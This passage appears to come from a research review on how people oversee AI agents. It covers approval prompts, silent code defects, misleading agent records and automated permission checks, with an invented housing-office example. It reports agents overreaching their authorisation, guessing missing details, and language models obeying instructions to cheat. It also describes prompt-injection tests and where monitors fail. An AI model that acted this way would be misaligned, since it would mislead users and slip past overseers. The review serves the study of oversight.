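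Whether people expect threats probably matters more. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed about a third of the threats, though players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands, whereas Anthropic's testers had no warning and saw one threat.

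About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the others refused nearly everything, while 7% of players approved every prompt.

Approval prompts can also tell users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed commands without their effects on files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

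Plain language alone does not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's stated goals, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words, with the amount or recipient.

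People asked to approve each action separately blocked 60% of the overreach. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked for human approval, and blocked 54%. A third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and blocked about 40%.

The rules failed mostly because few of them decided anything in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt, and then approved two thirds of the overreach shown in those prompts. Nearly half of the rule-writers approved at least one kind of action that they had said before the task the agent should never take. The rule-writers also felt as much in control as the other participants.

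Some of this overreach was harmless or even welcome. Almost everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and a person who approves an unrequested call may be choosing to extend the task, which is their right. That explanation is less convincing for letting the agent read bank transactions. The experiment used no real money or data, and people might guard their own more closely.

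### Defects that pass the tests

Supervisors can read a dangerous command in the prompt, but they have to look for a silent defect because it triggers no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the study's automated tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the tests missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

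In one task, code meant to total a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, nor would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Few of them had simply waved the code through, since in 65 tasks they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. The trouble was what they checked:

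| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In 23 tasks, the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. Judged only by their activity, these people would have seemed to be supervising fairly well.

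Confidence was no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 misses with valid ratings (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Participants could also tell, to some degree, when they had been more careful than usual. The 16 who caught one defect and missed the other rated their own thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught.

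Participants who were better at Python detected more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with detection. If this holds elsewhere, the housing office would gain more from an officer who understands homelessness cases than from one who has used many agents.

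Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, detection rates were about the same before (39%) and after (40%) a visible failure.

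The change between the two halves of the session was larger and better supported. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed in the second half and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result still suggests that telling supervisors what they missed is worth trying. Ruth has never had that kind of feedback, because nobody tells her about the family at place nineteen.

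### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Many agents show a record of their steps so that a person can verify the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent browses the web and a person can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions.

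In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two people noticed this, one because the system pointed it out and the other by watching at the right moment.

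The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the steps, a short text cited its evidence, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviewers identified wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

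Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent had visited the website and the directory of people in a logical order. This mistake is natural, because the record lists the steps anyone would take to price the aquarium passes: open the official site, look up the ticket prices, multiply by four and compare. But the record would look the same if the agent had guessed the child's price instead of finding it. A reviewer who compares the steps with what they would have done learns that the method is sound, then treats this as evidence that the agent carried it out properly.

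Checking each step would expose the guess, but the full record was long and repetitive. People tended to check the parts that were easy to verify and miss errors elsewhere. For example, they often checked the arithmetic, which can't reveal that one of the numbers was invented.

The third study tested a new display built around the specification, with links from each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Judging by the reported averages, reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

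When reviewers caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, although the study was small and the result is also consistent with no effect. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old (3.6). The checklist may have contributed to this because it relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met got a green tick.

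The reasons printed beside each name on Ruth's list could likewise make her more confident without showing her what the ranking agent never received.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A website may also be designed to mislead users with dark patterns, such as boxes ticked in advance, confusing questions or extra items slipped into the basket. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites with 16 kinds of dark patterns and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, doing another eight. They could stop the recording or let it continue, which counted as approval.

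Tang and colleagues report that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent than when working alone. But their table shows that avoidance rose in only ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. Some of the gains were large. People avoided harmful default settings 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when supervising.

They did this largely by being cautious and stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They often avoided a trick without recognising it. Stopping had no consequences for them in the experiment, but someone who needed the purchase would have been left without it.

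When supervising, participants also followed the agent's chosen path and overlooked the rest of the page, so they reported noticing dark patterns slightly less often than when they worked alone. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and thirteen had to guess why it had made a choice. Participants put effort into working out what the agent was doing, which left them less for judging the website.

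Supervisors did worst on the tricks where the agent would generally have left the decision to them. In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided eleven of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With supervisors, avoidance was at least 91% on those eleven but ranged from 25% to 82% on the other five. One of the five was a misleading demand to register an account, which participants tended to accept as normal practice.

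### Reviewing plans, with and without friction

Anthropic's figures suggest that people take plans more seriously than single actions, but there is little experimental support for shifting human attention to plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's step-by-step plan before it carried out everyday tasks such as currency transactions. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' summary, involvement in planning did not help people trust the agent appropriately. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by current standards, so its mistakes may not resemble those of newer agents.

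One possible remedy is friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes reviewers think before continuing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the drafts. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

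People who had to identify an assumption accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who had to consider what would happen if a step changed. But no group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Participants found the what-if question more helpful than the assumption question, although those who answered it accepted more faulty drafts.

In a second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumption question is instead associated with lower accuracy than no question. The results of the two analyses also conflict on whether people did better on faulty or sound plans, so one analysis may have its outcome coded backwards. Until somebody resolves this, the study is weak support for adding questions to plan reviews.

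Even with more friction, people reviewing a plan can't catch errors that aren't in it. The aquarium agent guessed the child's price after it had started work, when it failed to find the real one, so a person could have read the plan very carefully and found nothing wrong.

### What people caught, by type of error

The experiments used different people, tasks and error rates, so the percentages in this table can't be ranked against each other. The housing examples are invented.

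| Error | What a person could notice | How often people caught it | Housing-office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | The wording of one prompt | 14% in Anthropic's trial; about two thirds in Wauters's game | Deleting every applicant's records |
| Visible failure | A failed test and a comment | "Readily", according to Dissanayake and colleagues, who required a pass before the next task | The bank rejects a payment file |
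| Silent defect | Nothing, until someone tests the right case | 39% | The code counts rent arrears twice |
| Wrong answer behind a plausible record | A bad step somewhere in a long record | 54% in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study | A sound-looking list built on an incomplete file |
| Wrong assumption | A guess in the record, if the person reads that far | 3 of 6 for the child's price | A friend's sofa counts as a home |

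The visible failure is easy to catch because the system shows that something is wrong. To catch the silent defect and the wrong assumption, people had to work out what to look for, and knowledge of the subject helps with that. Everything testers needed to spot the dangerous command was on the screen, and most would presumably have recognised the danger if someone had asked them about that command alone. They lacked a reason to look at it, so more evidence would not have helped them much.

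It also matters whether people know their job is to find errors. Reviewers in the final Magentic-UI study only had to judge whether each result was correct, and half the results were wrong. They still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Ruth may miss more, because she has forty applications, a ringing telephone and no particular reason to think today's list is bad.

### Letting automated checks screen the actions

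If people are poor at approving actions one by one, a company can use an automated check for those approvals and have people review plans and exceptions. Broadly, the check lets routine actions proceed and stops risky ones. When it stops an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start and ask about individual actions only where the risk justifies it.

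The trial is good evidence that an automated check can stop plainly dangerous commands better than users who approve by habit. Anthropic's other evidence is harder to interpret. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who do riskier work may have chosen differently from the rest. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

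In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, 720 attempts to mislead the agent through planted instructions all failed against Anthropic's then-current models with the check on. With the check off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models' own resistance explains the result more than the check does.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is sensible, but Anthropic's own trial gives little reason to expect much from the review if it is just one more prompt. A person who sets aside time to examine one important change is in a better position than a tester on the fiftieth prompt, though nobody has yet shown how much better.

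The handling of exceptions is a weak point. In Yan's experiment, the screening model sent all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people then approved 46% of what it sent. Although they answered only ten prompts instead of eighteen, they approved overreach at a rate no lower than the 40% among people who answered all eighteen. The result could differ over months of real use. People may pay more attention to prompts that are rare, or they may lose the habit of judging.

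Checks also depend on knowing what the user authorised. Yan cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Unclear instructions therefore make it harder both for the agent to know what it may do and for the check to judge whether it went too far.

The larger gap is in errors that involve no risky action, such as a line of code that ignores refunds or a guessed ticket price. The check that Anthropic describes screens mainly for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A different check could test the work itself, but someone would first have to specify what correct work is.

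In the housing office, an automated check could stop an agent from wiping the records or paying a stranger, probably more reliably than Ruth could. But it would pass every step that put the family nineteenth, because reading a file, giving weight to a doctor's letter and sorting forty names are all ordinary actions within the agents' authority. If Karim reviewed the plan, he would find "rank applicants by vulnerability", which is what he had asked for.

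## Experiments on unclear instructions and when agents ask

An agent that noticed Karim's instruction was unclear could have asked him what he meant. Researchers usually test whether agents ask by removing details from a complete set of instructions. They give those details to a simulated user, typically another language model, which reveals them if the agent asks. This makes it easy to count what agents miss, but it is less informative about people because the simulated user already knows the answer.

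### How researchers build the tests

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from 500 reports of software problems that human annotators had judged complete. A language model shortened each report, removing mainly code snippets and error messages. When agents had to question a simulated user who held the full report, every model solved significantly more problems than it did without help. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate when it asked questions was 89% of its rate when given the full reports.

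In another experiment, agents received a mix of full and shortened reports and could choose whether to ask questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. When it was told that asking was critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of them and asked needlessly about 3% of the full ones. With the same instruction, Llama 3.1 70B asked about more than 90% of the full reports, while Qwen 3 Coder did not ask under any wording. These models are now old, but newer tests still measure whether an agent notices a gap, asks a useful question and uses the answer.

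The simulated user's rules determine which failures a test can detect. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that asks about an incomplete task receives the entire original instruction, so a vague question works as well as a precise one. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), has stricter rules. Each of its 300 coding and database tasks contains three to five gaps, and the simulated user answers only questions that target one of them, replying "irrelevant question" to any other.

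Real users are probably harder for agents to work with than simulated ones. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 451 people took the place of a benchmark's simulated users. The simulated users were wordier, more polite and more complete in their opening requests. Another benchmark, Collaborative Gym, tested agents with both kinds of user. According to a summary by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, collaboration improved performance with both, but communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users.

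### Agents that guess instead of asking

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of Trinh and colleagues' database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given every detail. When it had to ask for the missing details, its questions covered 61% of the gaps and it solved 39% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's questions covered 14% of the gaps, and it solved 5% of the tasks. No model solved even 10% of the coding tasks. A single unfilled gap is enough to fail a task, so an agent that found each gap 80% of the time, independently of the others, would find all four gaps in a typical task only 41% of the time.

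Newer models do much better. On the current leaderboard for these tasks, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77. Muse Wonder 1.0 has the highest score, 80. These scores don't match the paper's figures for the same models, so they can safely be compared only with each other.

Recent models still often guess when they act as personal assistants. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave phone agents 130 incomplete requests and a record of the user's past activity. The record contained some of the missing details, but only the user knew the rest. For example, if the user wants a table at "my usual restaurant", past bookings identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask how many people are coming. Claude Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required operations but got every detail right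 in only 48% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user knew, while the other six models asked for 11% to 26%.

Some of these agents never treated the missing detail as a choice. One booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in. Others noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often mentioned asking the user in its written reasoning but then guessed. Agents sent 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, which suggests that they are more likely to ask when they meet a visible obstacle than when a detail is missing.

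*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident, wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could help them notice that something was missing. "Most vulnerable" is similarly vague, but it sounds like a criterion, so an agent can start ranking without being stopped by the missing definition.

Agents also seldom ask what they are allowed to do. When *AM-Bench* left out the rules about permitted actions and data, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about the same share as with full instructions, but obeyed the missing rules in only 4.7% of runs. An agent could have asked before opening restricted material, though it is harsh to fail it for breaking an unstated rule. How often agents asked also depended on the software that runs the model. They asked in 26.6% of runs with one program and in 8.5% to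 10.7% with the other three.

### Questions that miss the point

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rewrote 74 computer tasks in their own words. Average task completion across nine models fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the rewritten ones. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Some of the other questions may still have been useful as confirmations.

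Forcing the agent to ask did not fix this. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion of the rewritten tasks fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. One reason may be that in 60% of the runs that scored worse than those with the original wording, the agent acted on what the user said and still got something wrong, so better questions would have done little to help. Only 17% of the lower-scoring runs lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned.

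An agent can also ask questions the person can't answer. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' tests, Deepseek-v2 often asked about details of the code that someone reporting a bug would be unlikely to know. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. By one measure, it gained nearly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Even after a user told Qwen which files to change, it sometimes searched for them again.

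Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in the wording was combining several questions in one. A busy person may answer the first part and overlook the rest. Ruth and Karim would find it easier to answer a single question about what "vulnerable" means than a paragraph that also asks about payment limits and the tone of the letters.

### Success and interruptions

Agents do better when they ask more, but many of the extra questions are unnecessary. Ning and colleagues tested this by having the agent, before it started work, compare the request with the user's history, list what was still unclear and ask about it. Pu and colleagues changed only whether they told the agent that the user was very busy and shouldn't be disturbed over details, or that the user was ready to answer.

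| Model and test | Condition | Questions sent per task | Share of questions that were needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, *iPrefBench* | Asks when it chooses | 0.24 | 60% | 39% of tasks fully right |
| | Checks for gaps first | 1.37 | 43% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, *iPrefBench* | Asks when it chooses | 0.21 | 71% | 26% of tasks fully right |
| | Checks for gaps first | 0.84 | 61% | 35% |
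| Claude Sonnet 4.5, *LHAW* | User described as busy | 0.41 | Not reported | 56% of checkpoints passed |
| | User described as waiting | 0.89 | Not reported | 65% |

For Claude Sonnet 5, checking first added 113 messages and about 15 successes per hundred tasks, or roughly eight interruptions for each extra success. For Qwen, the figure is about seven. That many interruptions is worthwhile for a housing payment but not for choosing a font.

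The trade-off also depends on how well a model chooses its questions. In one set of Pu and colleagues' tasks, asking raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked in more runs (97% versus 73%) and asked more questions each time.

Ning and colleagues' extra step improved results, but Li and colleagues' compulsory question did not. This may be because Ning's agent had to look for gaps first, while Li's only had to ask something. This is a guess, because the tasks and models also differed.

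### Methods for deciding when to ask

The simplest method is to have the agent estimate its confidence and ask when the estimate falls below a threshold, ideally one that reflects the value of asking described earlier. This can help when the agent notices a gap and would otherwise guess. It would not help the agent that accepted the app's travel dates, because that agent never registered any uncertainty about them.

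Another method is to sample several plans for the same instruction and check whether they disagree. Pu and colleagues did something similar to build their tests, running agents repeatedly on each shortened instruction and comparing the results. Their procedure also shows how the method can fail. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" is shortened to "find all users", every run may agree on the wrong task. The ranking agent could likewise produce ten plans that all favour doctors' letters, and their agreement would not show what Karim wanted.

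Training can teach an agent to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for finding gaps in its instructions and for asking relevant questions. It improved at both and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and database tasks. However, the simulated person in the training always had the answer, so the model got no practice with an officer who is unsure or changes their mind.

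Fixed rules require less judgment from the agent. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing checkpoints into an application's specification, where the software pauses for permission or clarification. Such a rule could make the agents stop whenever an instruction contains a ranking word that the city hasn't defined. The difficulty, as with Baum and colleagues' escalation triggers, is that somebody has to foresee the case.

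Many gaps in instructions only appear once work is under way, so an agent that has to ask all its questions before starting can miss them. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 see only the description of a database task, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

Waiting to ask can also make agents less likely to succeed. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of delay in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by stopping agents from asking and supplying the missing information at set points. In one group of tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through and 40% if they never did. Telling agents early which data to use helped less than telling them the goal early, but it still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

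In one group of coding tasks, agents that learned a missing rule or threshold at the 90% point succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The housing instruction probably belongs with these tasks, since Gulati and colleagues use categories from Pu and colleagues, who classify an undefined "top" in "top customers" as a missing rule. Reordering forty names is also quick, so a late answer would still help Ruth if it came before the payments went out.

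### How a question can shape the answer

Real people may revise their answers. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies often changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked. Karim might sincerely say that medical risk comes first, then see the family in the car at place nineteen and change his mind.

Asking a question may also prompt the person answering to add new requirements. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask about website tasks whose instructions were already complete, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the instructions. The simulated user was a language model, so the result is weak evidence about people, but an officer who gets an unexpected question may also feel obliged to add a condition.

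Suppose the agent asks Karim, "Should I continue to prioritise medical need?" This question presents one option as established practice and mentions no others. Karim could easily say yes between two phone calls. If the agent instead asked, "What makes one applicant more vulnerable than another?", he might start with homelessness. Psychologists have found in many other settings that wording, order and defaults affect what people choose. Benk and Miller found, using word puzzles, that an AI recommendation can change how much evidence people require.

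The clarification benchmarks don't measure this influence. They score an agent against requirements the researchers fixed beforehand, so they can't show whether a differently worded question would have led a person to want something else. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user also says when it lacks a detail, whereas a person offered two options may pick one to be helpful.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by randomly giving each housing officer an open question, a list of options, the same list in reverse order, or a list with one option marked "recommended". If the share who put homelessness first changed a lot between versions, whoever worded the question would be making some of the city's policy.

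### Applying this to "put the most vulnerable first"

Ning and colleagues distinguish details in the records from details that only the user knows, which is a good start for the housing office. But in both cases, an answer already exists, and the office also has to deal with questions that nobody has yet decided, such as conflicts of values. Trinh and colleagues exclude any gap that lacks a single unambiguous answer, so a high score on their test is no evidence that an agent can recognise a policy choice.

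| What the agent needs to know | Where the answer is | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the city's housing rules define "vulnerable"? | Records | Look it up and tell the officers which rule it is using |
| Who has nowhere to sleep tonight? | Application letters and tenancy records | Extract it, and contact the applicant if the files conflict |
| Has a shelter promised Ruth a family room by telephone? | Ruth knows | Ask Ruth |
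| Did Karim mean risk of death, risk of sleeping outdoors, or inability to cope without help? | Karim knows, if he had one in mind | Ask before ranking, and accept "I hadn't decided" as an answer |
| Does a friend's sofa count as a home? | The rules, or nowhere yet | Check the rules, then ask for a decision if they are silent |
| Does illness or homelessness count for more when they conflict? | Nowhere yet | Ask someone with the authority to set the priority and give reasons |

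The agents might try to settle the last question from past decisions, as a phone agent infers someone's usual restaurant. Relying on Ruth's two hundred signatures would be a mistake, because they would seem to show that the office prefers medical cases when only the ranking agent did. Her decisions from before the agents arrived would be better evidence of her own judgment, though not necessarily of what the city wants today.

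A longer history could also make the agents less likely to ask. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the user's full history instead of none, it made better inferences from that history but asked for 21% of the details only the user could provide, down from 34%.

The agents would do better to rank the forty applicants under each of Karim's three possible meanings. If eight people make the top twelve on all three lists, their payments can go ahead, and the agents need to ask the officers only about the other four grants. The agents can explain what each meaning would change without recommending one.

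It is harder to decide whether to show Karim the names at that point. He may choose a rule without understanding its consequences if he can't see the names, but seeing them may lead him to choose whichever rule helps the family he feels sorriest for. He could set the priority first, then look at the names and write down his reason if he changes the priority, so that the city can tell whether he corrected an oversight or made an exception.

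## Experiments on ethical judgment in work shared with AI

An unclear instruction can be convenient for the person who gives it. Suppose the city's finance director tells the housing agents to "get the cost per household down". The agents could do this by ranking families below single people, who need smaller rooms, and the director would never have to write that rule or even think of it.

Experiments can show whether people exploit such vagueness, and how their moral choices change when an AI system advises them or acts for them. They are less able to show whether those choices got worse, because that requires a standard of right conduct, which few moral choices have.

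### Delegating a task with a reason to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll in private, reports the number, and earns that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways:

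- Explicit rules: they stated which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- Examples: they chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from. One set was honest, one sometimes inflated the number, and one always gave a six.
- A general goal: they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Half did, and their results were very similar.

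Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. With explicit rules, a cheat has to write something like "if the die shows one, report six". Turning a dial towards profit has much the same effect without requiring the person to spell out the lie. Ignorance of what the machine will do is a less likely explanation, at least when people instruct it by choosing a set of examples. When a separate group predicted what a machine would do after learning from each set, the most common prediction was correct.

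The theory doesn't explain all the results. Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to decline with explicit rules, where the cheating is blatant. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

The 15% figure also calls for caution because a person who set the dial at random would choose its one fully honest position, out of seven, 14% of the time. Some participants may have seen a middle position as a sensible compromise rather than an order to lie. However, the results held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead of counting honest people.

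People can also instruct a machine in ordinary language, as Ruth and Karim do. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter of the instructions called for some cheating, and participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. But language models were much more likely than human agents to obey. The models carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating in the die task, and about 60% in a similar task where people could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 25% to 40% across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money.

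Adding a warning to the instructions made the models less obedient. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting in that particular task, placed at the end of the user's message. This is hard to do at scale because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating.

The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old. Current models may refuse more often, but not necessarily, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. The results for the dial and the examples should stay relevant longer because they concern what people ask for.

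A human clerk who realised that the finance director was pushing families down the list might object. If agents replace the clerk, the city loses a check it may never have counted as oversight. To remedy this, the agents could turn the director's goal into explicit rules and ask the director to confirm them, such as "rank families below single people". Fewer directors might agree to that rule than to a cost target, but Köbis and colleagues did not test what people do when a machine spells out their vague goal.

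### Sharing triage decisions with an agent

An honest report of a die roll has to match the die. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it has nothing so definite to go by. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had seven health professionals make such choices in a simulated pandemic. In each round, they sent 16 patients to intensive care, to a ward or home. Beds were scarce, and patients who waited for a decision got sicker. After a round alone, the participants tried three ways of working with an agent:

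- Advice: the agent recommended a treatment and the person decided.
- Shared work: the agent kept routine cases and passed moral dilemmas to the person, who could reassign any patient.
- Autonomy: the agent decided every case using values the person had stated beforehand. The person watched but could not overrule it.

Five of the seven participants ranked the advice design first. It gave them a sense of control, and they felt responsible for the patients. But many of them changed their decision when the agent disagreed, because they assumed it represented what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. In fact, the researchers had based the advice on the answers of ten non-experts, who knew less than the participants and had sorted the patients with no limit on beds.

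The agent's explanations might have made participants more critical, but they rarely read them under time pressure. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," said one participant about the autonomous agent. Sharing the work was faster, but most participants found it hard to keep track of the overall situation. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because they could no longer use any bed the agent filled.

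Participants were uncomfortable with the autonomous agent and did not feel responsible for its decisions, even though it followed values they had given it. None felt that stating those values had given them control. This casts some doubt on Baum and colleagues' proposal that a principal should govern an agent through a written agenda and answer for the results. However, the "values" were answers to four questions about age, profession, gender and family, and each answer changed a patient's score by only a quarter of a point. Someone who wrote and revised a full agenda might feel more like its author.

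This was early work, with seven participants who all tried the designs in the same order. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 21 people from outside medicine and varied the order of the three team designs. When the agent decided alone, participants reported less moral load, the strain of making choices they would rather avoid. Their ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between designs.

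The quality of the decisions did differ. A triage expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Teams that shared the work complied most often, followed by people with an adviser and then the autonomous agent. The housing office could miss a difference like this if it only asked its officers whether they felt in control.

Van den Bosch and colleagues also checked whether decisions matched the participants' personal values, such as their views on favouring patients who work in medicine. They found no relationship in any condition, including the one where the agent used those values to decide. The measure may have been too weak to detect the values' influence, so the experiment can't show which design served people's values best.

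### Who notices how an agent shares out decisions

An agent that chooses which dilemmas to pass to a person affects how much moral judgment that person gets to exercise. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), 72 people took part in simulated firefighting with two agents. Each agent estimated the moral sensitivity of decisions such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim, and passed a decision to the person if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The agents had different thresholds, so one passed on 71% of decisions and the other 19%.

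Only 53% of participants noticed the difference. Of those who did, 58% preferred the agent that left more to them and 29% preferred the other. Ruth might also not notice if an update made the housing agents refer far fewer cases to her, especially if the lists still looked reasonable.

Participants could take any decision back from the agent. They did so more often when it described the possible consequences of each option than when it showed which factors had produced its estimate or gave no explanation. This finding is useful for designing approval screens, but it is less clear whether describing consequences leads to better decisions. The explanations made no measurable difference to how many victims the teams rescued, and most teams rescued everyone.

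### How far a chatbot can shift moral judgments

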